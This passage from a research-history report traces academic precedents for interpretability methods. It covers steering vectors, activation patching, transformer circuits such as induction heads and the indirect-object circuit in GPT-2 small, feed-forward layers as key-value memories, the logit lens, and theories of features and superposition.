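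In 2023, Turner and colleagues, whose work came out of the AI safety community, described a simpler procedure. They ran the model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations as it generated text. Because this needed only one pair of prompts and no optimisation, it made steering much easier to try, but the central idea of adding a vector to a frozen model's activations was already more than a year old.

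Saphra and Wiegreffe trace both papers to arithmetic on word vectors, which word2vec made popular in 2013. They quote Belinkov's 2023 complaint that a new paper on controlling language models through their representations had ignored about five years of earlier work.

Subramani's paper came five months too late to count as a precedent under this report's dating rule. Giulianelli's 2018 intervention falls within the independent period, and it also pushed activations in a direction that changed the output. But it needed the right answer to compute a new correction for each sentence, and vectors that could be reused across sentences came later.

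### Who got the credit

In his 2022 guide for newcomers, Neel Nanda mistakenly credited activation patching to the ROME paper. He could have found the earlier source through that paper's citations, since Meng and colleagues present causal tracing as an application of the mediation analysis that Vig's team introduced in 2020. Belinkov was an author of both papers.

One guide is weak evidence about a whole community, but this one was popular, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that other tutorials often start their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. Contact between the groups seems to have been uneven. Newcomers read individual academic papers, including Clark's and Voita's work on attention heads, without learning the literature around them. Many therefore encountered patching as a recent technique, although academics had already been using it for two years.

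The precedent for patching and causal abstraction is very strong. Between April and June 2020, the groups around Vig, Geiger and Elazar, with no authors in common, published causal interventions on BERT or GPT-2, and Geiger's group had a formal theory a year later. Patching had passed the first three stages of arrival before the independent period ended, and arguably the fourth, since Vig's experiments extended to the largest version of GPT-2. Giulianelli's team had Dutch public research funding, and Geiger's 2021 paper credits Facebook and Google. There is therefore no delay to estimate for patching or causal abstraction. The case for steering vectors is weaker because it rests on a paper published just after the cutoff.

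The academic experiments had a narrower aim than much of the work that followed. Each began with a property or an algorithm the researchers had chosen in advance, and measured the effect of single components or groups of them. Vig's team identified the ten heads that accounted for most of the gender effect, but did not trace which of those heads passed information to which.

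## Circuits in transformers

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. This definition is coarser than the one in *Zoom In*, where the nodes were features. A list of important heads, such as the ten that Vig and colleagues found, is not yet a circuit because it leaves out the interactions between them.

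The edges matter because they add predictions that researchers can test. Suppose two heads affect whether a model predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". From a list of heads, we would learn only that removing either one makes the prediction worse. With a circuit, a researcher might also claim that one head marks "keys" as the subject and a later head uses this mark to find it. The researcher can test that claim by cutting only the path between the two heads, which should make the later head attend to the wrong word.

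### Reading a head from its weights

Much of the later work on transformer circuits uses the mathematics in Anthropic's December 2021 study of tiny attention-only models. In it, Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computation itself. What a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a head in layer 3 can send information to a head in layer 9 by writing in directions that the layers between them don't use.

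Each head uses only a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, but the stream is still crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Some heads and neurons seem only to clear space by erasing what others wrote.

A head has four weight matrices, which Elhage and colleagues combined into two. Ignoring a scaling factor, the score that decides how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ is

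$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

and the vector that token $j$ contributes, before weighting, is

$$W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which positions an attention head attends to, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them. Researchers can study the two separately.

In a model with a single attention layer, both matrices act directly on token embeddings. Multiplying them by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One shows which tokens attend to which, and the other shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

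These tables can reveal mistakes before anyone runs the model. One head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Because the head stores where to look separately from what to copy, it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Elhage and colleagues rewrite the model's output as a sum over paths through its layers. They note that Dong and colleagues had already derived this structure. Dong and colleagues studied what attention networks can express in principle, but did not use the paths to work out what particular heads in a trained language model do.

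### Induction heads in two steps

In a two-layer transformer, an attention head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The earlier head's output can enter the later head's query or key, which changes which positions the later head attends to, or its value, which changes what it copies.

Their main example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head raises the probability of "B". This takes two steps:

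1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The vector at "B" now also records that the preceding token was "A".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the latest "A" and looks for a position whose preceding token was also "A". It finds "B", attends to it and copies it.

The mathematics shows why this needs two layers. Suppose the previous-token head puts all its weight on the token before, and write $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ for its output-value matrix. After the first layer, the vector at position $j$ is $x_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} x_{j-1}$, so the induction head's score includes the term

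$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

An induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is large when token $i$ matches the token before position $j$. In a one-layer model, a head's score depends only on tokens $i$ and $j$, so the head cannot use what came before $j$.

Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation of induction heads on random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though ordinary word statistics are useless on such text. The weights also had the pattern the explanation requires, with one matrix product matching identical tokens and another copying them. They later found a software error in their diagram of how the heads connect. The corrected diagram still shows the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

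Academics had seen half of this circuit in 2019, when Kovaleva's and Voita's teams described heads that attend to a neighbouring token. Neither team showed how a later head used the information from these heads. A previous-token head looks trivial in an attention map, and its role becomes clear only from its connection to the later head.

Even this circuit is incomplete by the strictest standard. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a full account of the path from input to output would also have to cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it.

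### Evidence from small and large models

Three months later, Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* made the much bigger claim that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning here means that a model predicts later tokens better because it has more text to draw on. The team measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage.

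"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, in the geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor the abrupt improvement in in-context learning.

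Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, so the team also intervened. They changed the architecture so that a head's key could mix in the previous token, which makes induction possible with one layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had without the change. The team also removed heads one at a time from small models. In the small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads.

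The team's own rating of the evidence is more cautious than the headline claim:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no experiments that removed heads from the large models, and it uses at most 15 snapshots of each one's training, compared with 200 for the small models. Larger models also have more heads, so other kinds of composition could form at the same time as induction heads and account for much of the in-context learning. The paper gives examples of induction heads in its largest model that translate between languages or match abstract patterns, but these few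 examples don't establish what share of in-context learning such heads provide. The evidence supports the claim that induction heads provide most in-context learning well for toy models, but extending it to the models people use is only a plausible extrapolation.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues, mostly at Redwood Research, looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model trained for ordinary use. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences.

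Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, which is activation patching restricted to chosen paths from a head to later components. They present it as a generalisation of Vig's mediation analysis. They took the replacement activations from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

The circuit works roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and register that the name has appeared before. Induction heads reach the same result by another route, with help from previous-token heads.
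2. At the final word, four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass this information to the queries of later heads.
3. Three name-mover heads use those queries to avoid "John". They attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

Much of the information that the S-inhibition heads pass on is the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. The name movers then attend less to that position, whatever name is there.

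The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, which may limit the loss from confident mistakes. Eight backup name movers start copying the name only when the ordinary name movers are knocked out. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three ordinary name movers, the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%.

They set three tests for the circuit:

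- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model. With the other heads replaced by their average outputs, the score gap was 87% of the original 3.56.
- **Completeness:** removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do the same damage to both. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, almost the entire original gap.
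- **Minimality:** every head should matter. Each one made a difference of at least 1% of the original gap in some setting.

Faithfulness was a weak test. A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score gap, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head version, but did much worse on completeness. The 87% also depends on feed-forward layers that the experiments left intact. The model could not do the task with only the first of these layers. Wang and colleagues did not work out what the layers contribute, and could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

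If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while mentioning John there instead lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy, 79.7%, for the same model on the task, probably because an answer counted as correct only if "Mary" was the model's top prediction. Wang and colleagues required only that "Mary" score higher than "John".

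### Toy tasks and manual labour

Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT who had given Wang's team feedback, criticised this style of research in 2023. He argued that researchers rarely explained why they had chosen a task, so they might be reporting only the ones that worked. He also objected that the tasks had solutions a person could guess in advance, whereas engineers use neural networks for problems where nobody can write down the solution. Finally, each circuit took skilled people a lot of work to find, so the approach would not scale to large models. Casper still praised the ablation tests on the indirect-object circuit.

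He was right about the indirect-object task, whose solution can be stated in one sentence. Wang and colleagues said they chose it partly for that reason. But a toy task can have a surprising mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) using Fourier transforms, a method researchers understood only after analyzing the model's internals.

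Automation most directly addressed the complaint about labour. In April 2023, Wang's co-author Conmy and several colleagues published an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and deletes every edge whose removal barely changes the output. For a task in which GPT-2 small compares two years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. People still had to choose the task and interpret the result.

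The choice of nodes was another problem. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers are poor units for taking a network apart, because neurons and heads often do several unrelated jobs and a representation may spread over several layers. In March 2024, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues, used features from sparse autoencoders as nodes instead. In one test, a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies had come to rely on gender. The researchers removed the features that looked related to gender, and the classifier did much better on biographies where gender did not predict profession. This was a useful application of the kind Casper wanted. The paper's academic co-authors included Bau and Belinkov, but Open Philanthropy had funded Marks's post in Bau's laboratory, so the paper is not evidence of what academics would have done on their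 own.

Anthropic extended circuit analysis to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in March 2025. The researchers built a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers out of sparse features. For a single prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

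Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person could need hours to interpret the graph, which captured only part of the computation. The graphs also treated the attention weights as fixed, so they could not explain why attention heads attended to particular tokens. Anthropic published a partial fix for this in July 2025. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make circuits simpler by training transformers in which most weights are zero.

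Casper's objection to toy tasks is therefore much weaker now, but his objection to the labour involved still holds. Giving the work to AI agents creates a new problem, because descriptions of the famous circuits are now in models' training data. An agent that appears to find the indirect-object circuit may only be repeating a description of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes this circuit and its main classes of heads, but wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery.

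### Number units in a recurrent network

Academics had described a circuit in a language model a year before *Zoom In*. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (March 2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues sought a "mechanistic understanding" of how an LSTM chooses between singular and plural verbs, and called what they found a "neural circuit".

Lakretz and colleagues studied a network with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia text. They set each unit to zero in turn, and only two removals consistently brought accuracy down to about chance on the hardest sentences. Each of these two units mattered for only one grammatical number. Removing unit 988 lowered accuracy on sentences with singular subjects, like "the boy near the cars greets", from 87.2% to 54.2%, and removing unit 776 lowered accuracy on those with plural subjects, like "the boys near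 the car greet", from 92.0% to 48.0%.

They then worked out how the units store number. An LSTM unit updates its memory $C_t$ at each word by

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t$$

where $\tilde{C}_t$ is new information and the two gates, $f_t$ and $i_t$, lie between 0 and 1. At the subject, the singular unit clears its old memory ($f_t$ near 0) and stores the new number ($i_t$ near 1). Over the words "near the cars", it keeps $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, so the plural noun cannot overwrite the memory. Just before the verb, another gate releases the stored number. The unit's outgoing weights then favour singular verb forms over plural ones.

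This mechanism needs something to control when the gates open and close. Lakretz and colleagues separately looked for units that track sentence structure, and found one that registers a phrase between the subject and the verb. This syntax unit had strong connections to the number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) explains that syntax units may signal to the number units when to store and release the information.

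This is a circuit in the sense used here, with nodes, connections and causal tests, and the main findings held when the researchers retrained the network from different starting points. However, they did not test faithfulness as Wang and colleagues later did, by keeping the circuit and removing everything else. They also found ten other units that tracked the number of the most recent noun, but left others to explain them fully. Most importantly, they studied an LSTM, which has no attention heads, so their work offered no way to trace how one head's output enters another head's query or key.

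Academics continued studying subject-verb agreement in transformers. In 2021, Finlayson and colleagues, including Belinkov and Linzen, applied mediation analysis to GPT-2 and similar models. They identified which neurons affected the choice of verb form but did not trace the connections among those neurons.

Attempts to recover an algorithm from a trained network are older still. In the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite-state automata (simple machines that move between a fixed set of states) from recurrent networks. Barez and colleagues compare automated circuit discovery and attribution graphs to this work. Those recurrent networks were small and trained on artificial languages, and an automaton describes the states a network passes through but not which weights produce them.

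### Feed-forward layers as memories

On feed-forward layers, academics were ahead. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out because they had made little progress in understanding them, and called this a major weakness. A year earlier, in December 2020, Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy had already proposed an account in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They wrote the layer as a sum over its neurons:

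$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron has a key $k_i$ (its incoming weights) and a value $v_i$ (its outgoing weights). When the running vector $x$ matches the key, the neuron adds its value to the residual stream. The later ROME editing method instead treated a whole layer's neuron activations as a single key.

Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia. For each of 160 keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most. People with NLP training found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. Lower layers responded mostly to surface patterns, such as a shared last word, and upper layers more to topics. To interpret the values, the team multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. In the upper layers, the top-scoring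 word matched the word that followed the key's most activating passage more often than expected by chance, though in only a few percent of cases.

Their 2022 follow-up treated the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum of updates that promote particular concepts. They increased the activation of a few values that promoted harmless words, which cut GPT-2's toxic output by almost half.

Geva and colleagues' research came close to circuit analysis, since it gave each neuron an input condition and an effect on the output, and described how later layers refine earlier predictions. But it did not identify edges between individual components, which would require showing that a particular neuron fires because of what a particular attention head or earlier neuron wrote to the residual stream. Many neurons also had keys that matched several unrelated patterns, so they had no single meaning as nodes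 in a circuit.

### The logit lens

In an August 2020 forum post, a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist had already described a way to project a vector onto the vocabulary, called the logit lens. The method takes the running vector after any layer and multiplies it by the matrix the model normally applies only after its last layer. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. In GPT-2, these predictions usually become more sensible from layer to layer.

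Academics had related methods. In 2019, Elbayad and colleagues at Facebook trained translation models to produce an answer at several depths, so that easy words would need less computation. Because those models were trained to answer early, studying them could not show whether an ordinary model's middle layers already contain a usable prediction. Probes work on ordinary models but need labelled data and a new classifier. The logit lens needs neither because it uses the model's own output matrix. Geva's team published its projection of individual neurons four months after the post.

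The logit lens also has a weakness similar to a probe's. Saphra and Wiegreffe group the two together and note that critics find the lens's causal explanation largely incomplete. The lens shows a running total but not what each component added. Elhage and colleagues distinguished their own method from the lens on this point, because theirs traces each head's separate contribution through the weights. The logit lens post doesn't belong clearly to either research community. It appeared on a forum popular with safety researchers, but it presented a technical observation about GPT-2, and academics reached nearly the same idea within months.

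### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, June 2021) describes a programming language called RASP, whose main operations mirror the parts of a transformer. "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks those that satisfy a condition, as a query-key matrix does. "Aggregate" averages values over the marked positions, as an output-value matrix helps to do. Other operations act on each position separately, like a feed-forward layer. The paper gives RASP programs for sorting, counting tokens and checking brackets, along with the number of layers and heads each would need.

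RASP can also compose selections, using the result of one in the next. An induction head can be written as two selections. The first fetches the previous token at every position, and the second finds positions where that fetched token equals the current one. So academics had a precise language for the algorithm six months before Anthropic published the circuit.

But Weiss and colleagues started with known programs and did not try to recover an unknown one from a language model. They showed that small transformers trained on the same tasks could learn the programs' solutions. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, which lets circuit researchers test their methods on models whose mechanisms are already known.

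By December 2021, academics had described the idea of a circuit in a language model and demonstrated one in an LSTM of the kind then in use. For transformers, they had a theory of paths through attention layers, an account of individual feed-forward neurons, a language for composed attention, and causal tests for single components. Nobody had combined these to trace one attention head's output into another head in a trained transformer, and no research programme had formed around that goal.

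## Features and superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns is an awkward node for a circuit, so researchers have tried to describe models in terms of features instead. But they don't agree on what a feature is. Superposition, the best-known explanation for such neurons, also has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

### What counts as a feature

A researcher who calls "plural" a feature of a language model might mean that it is a human concept that a probe can predict from the model's activations. She might mean that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. Or she might mean that it is a unit of the model's own computation, which could match the grammatical concept of plural exactly, partly or not at all.

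In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted to define a feature in terms of the model's own computation, but found this difficult. They rejected calling any function of the input a feature, because a mixture such as "cat plus car" would then count as much as "cat". They also did not want to require that people understand every feature, since a model that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure nobody has named. They settled loosely on defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. It also gives little help in judging a proposed feature that no existing network has a neuron for.

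Barez and colleagues add a causal condition by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and affects how the model expresses it. By this standard, phrase boundaries are not features in BERT's last layer, because a probe could read them there but BERT predicted words just as well after Elazar's team removed them.

Who gets credit for finding features depends on how "feature" is defined. By 2020, BERTology researchers had identified many features in the sense of human concepts that a probe can decode. They had identified far fewer in the sense of units of the model's own computation, because most of their studies started from linguists' labels.

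### Directions before transformers

The idea of meaningful directions came from word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that simple arithmetic on the vectors could solve analogies:

$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}} \approx v_{\text{queen}}$$

If this holds, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", and that vector is a direction for gender. The word2vec software, which Mikolov's team at Google released the same year, made the example famous. The pattern is less general than the example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

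The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from word vectors to any layer of a network. It treats an activation as a sum,

$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks should favour this format because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and so can pick out a direction in a single step.

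Academic NLP researchers had worked with the idea for almost a decade before the name caught on. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022, some of them about human or animal cognition, and 612 by December 2025. They credit the surge to *Toy Models of Superposition*.

### Looking for meaning in single neurons

A neuron is a direction that lies along a coordinate axis. In 2015 and 2016 academics inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation.

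The best-known example is the "sentiment neuron" of 2017. Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its 4,096 units turned out to track whether the review was positive or negative. A classifier using only that unit was almost as accurate on film reviews as one using all the units, and fixing the unit's value changed the sentiment of the text the network generated. The researchers were trying to learn useful representations from unlabelled text, and their paper was not about AI risk.

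In 2019 two papers from overlapping groups at MIT and the Qatar Computing Research Institute made the search systematic. Dalvi's method relied on probe weights and so needed a labelled concept, while Anthony Bau and colleagues worked without labels. They trained several translation models separately and ranked each neuron by how well the neurons of another model could predict its activity, because they expected different models to learn the same important properties. Deleting the top-ranked neurons damaged translation most. They could also change the tense of a translated verb by setting the activations of particular neurons, but had less success with gender and number.

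Bau's method is important here because it started from the network instead of a linguist's list of properties. It also relied on the idea that similar features form in different networks, more than a year before *Zoom In* listed this as one of its three claims.

Whether it makes sense to study single neurons depends on the part of the model. Inside a feed-forward layer, a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such function, so a feature could lie along any direction. The distinction isn't perfect, since BERT's outlier dimensions lie along particular axes of its residual stream.

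### Neurons with several meanings

The academics Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas published a method in June 2020 for describing neurons that no single concept fits. For each neuron, they searched for the logical formula that best matched the inputs that activated it, such as "water or river, but not blue" for a neuron in an image model. Some formulas joined related concepts into a sensible category, while others joined concepts with nothing obvious in common, as one would expect from a polysemantic neuron. In a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, many neurons matched shallow cues, such as words shared by the two sentences. But the search could use only concepts that someone had already labelled, and the paper came out three months after *Zoom In* described polysemantic neurons, so it is a weak precedent for the idea of polysemanticity.

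In April 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google, including Wattenberg and Viégas, reported that a BERT neuron can appear to have one meaning when it has several. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one dataset often shared a clear pattern, but in a different dataset the same neuron often showed a different pattern that was just as clear. The researchers called this an "interpretability illusion" and attributed it partly to the fact that each common dataset covers only a small slice of possible English sentences. Directions that combined several neurons produced the same illusion.

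The warning applies to Geva's study of feed-forward layers too, since its patterns came from the strongest passages in a single source, Wikipedia.

None of this explains why neurons are polysemantic. Superposition is one possible cause, but Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons formed even though the network had enough neurons for every feature.

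### Two meanings of superposition

In the weaker sense, superposition means that a vector is a sum of several meaningful parts. The vector (3, 4), for example, might be three units of "plural" along one axis plus four units of "past tense" along the other. With two features and two dimensions, each feature has its own axis.

In the stronger sense of "superposition", a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Three features in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so at least two of them must interfere with each other. *Zoom In* and *Toy Models of Superposition* both use the word in this sense.

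### Word senses as a sum

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, had much of both meanings. They worked at Princeton, posted the paper in January 2016 and published a revised version in 2018. Their question was what a word vector represents when the word has several senses. "Tie", for example, can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Suppose someone labelled every "tie" in a large body of text with its sense and trained a separate vector for each. Arora and colleagues claimed that the ordinary vector would be close to a weighted average of these:

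$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{\text{clothing}} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{\text{match}}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ count how often each sense occurs. If "tie" meant clothing 300 times and a match 100 times, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25.

They derived this from a simple model of how text arises. Each short stretch of text has a topic vector $c$, and the probability of a word $w$ is proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v_w)$. Under this model, a word's vector is the average of the vectors around it, multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every word. "Tie" appears in both clothing and sports contexts, so the average over all its contexts is a weighted average of the clothing average and the sports average.

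To test the claim on words whose senses they already knew, they chose random pairs of words, replaced both members of each pair with a single invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the invented words. They then compared these vectors with the weighted averages the theory predicted, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for random ones. For GloVe vectors, the average similarity was 0.91 with either 10 or 1,000 pairs. It fell to 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

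For the stronger meaning, they looked for a fixed set of directions from which they could build every word vector, using at most five for each vector. The best set had about 2,000 directions in a space of 300 dimensions, and repeated searches from different random starts found largely the same ones. Four of the directions for "tie" were close to words about clothing, league seasons, drawn matches and electrical wires, while a fifth, close to words for opera singers, was a mistake.

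This is a clear precedent. NLP researchers used vectors of this kind every day, and the paper credits the US National Science Foundation, the Simons Foundation, the US Navy's research office and IBM. The precedent is limited because each word has the same vector in every sentence, and the theory explains only why sense vectors add together. It does not explain why a network would fit 2,000 directions into 300 dimensions, or how a later layer could use one of them without picking up the others.

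### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* addressed the missing part with networks small enough to understand completely. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each the strength of one feature. Every number is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to recover it:

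$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The $i$-th column of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

With $n = 5$ features of unequal importance and $m = 2$ dimensions, the number of features the trained network represents depends heavily on sparsity. If all the features are usually present, it represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the others. At 80% sparsity it represents four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represents all five, arranged in a pentagon.

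The pentagon shows how this can work. Features A to E are equally important, and their vectors have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart, with no bias. The interference between two features is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for non-neighbours. The table shows what happens when A is present at full strength, and when A and C are present together.

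| Feature | Angle | Only A: before ReLU | Only A: after ReLU | A and C: before ReLU | A and C: after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only A is present, ReLU removes the large negative interference at C and D but leaves the small positive interference at B and E, so the squared error is 0.19. A network that stored only two of the five features would have no error on those two and an error of 1 on each of the other three, or 0.6 on average, so the pentagon is better. Without ReLU, the pentagon's error would be 1.5. Shortening the vectors could reduce it only to 0.6, so a purely linear network gains nothing from superposition.

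A negative bias can remove the remaining 0.31, but it also reduces weak but genuine signals. The trained networks therefore have only a slightly negative bias, along with slightly longer vectors.

When A and C are both present, the strongest output is for B, which is absent. Superposition therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. At 95% sparsity, exactly one of the five features is present in 20% of inputs, and two or more in only 2%. At 50% sparsity, two or more are present in 81% of inputs.

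The larger toy networks had more structure. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. Features that tended to occur together were at right angles where possible, while features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. This fits the example in *Zoom In* of car signals stored in dog neurons. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same network with equally important features, identifies an intermediate stage in which the network holds more features than it has dimensions but still drops some features.

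Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic toy-model results before publication, so these are solid, but their relevance to real models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues noted that their theory fits some observations, such as the higher share of polysemantic neurons in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are presumably rarer. But they thought the neat geometry might be partly a quirk of the toy network.

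### What was new in 2022

Elhage and colleagues wrote that feature superposition was not a novel idea. They traced its origins in neural networks to earlier speculation about polysemantic neurons and to *Superposition of many models into one* (2019), which describes storing several complete models in a single set of weights. They did not count Arora's work on word senses as an origin, even though Arora's paper had used the phrase "linear superposition" six years before theirs.

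Elhage and colleagues added to Arora's work an account of when training produces superposition. Arora's team recovered the directions with a separate algorithm, but Elhage's toy network recovers its own features with one layer and a ReLU, much as the next layer of a real network might. Elhage's team also trained a toy network to compute absolute values on features that stayed in superposition.

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics from the 2000s, had already established that a few measurements are enough to recover a long list of numbers if most of them are zero. Its algorithms are more powerful than a single network layer, and they need a measurement matrix with suitable properties. The toy network learns its own matrix and can ignore unimportant features. The mathematics still gives a limit: to recover $n$ features of which $k$ are present at once, the number of dimensions must grow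 roughly as

$$m \propto k \log(n/k)$$

If $k$ stays fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with $m$. If a fixed share of all features is present at once, as Elhage and colleagues assumed, $k$ grows with $n$, and the number of features grows only in proportion to $m$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) limits the number of features present per input and concludes that a layer can store exponentially many features in a form the next layer can easily use.

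Older research on distributed representation, which goes back to Hinton's work in the 1980s, used "distributed" for two kinds of code. For example, eight neurons could represent sixteen objects that combine four shapes with four colours, using one neuron per shape and one per colour. Four neurons could also represent them, using a different on-off pattern for each object. Both codes are distributed, but only the four-neuron code represents more features than it has neurons, and it fails if two objects appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* made the chance of features appearing together central to its theory.

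Academics were therefore the first to propose superposition and to demonstrate it on word vectors in ordinary use. Anthropic was the first to offer a theory of when superposition should occur in a network layer, but demonstrated this only on toy networks, which counts as stating the idea in this report's stages.

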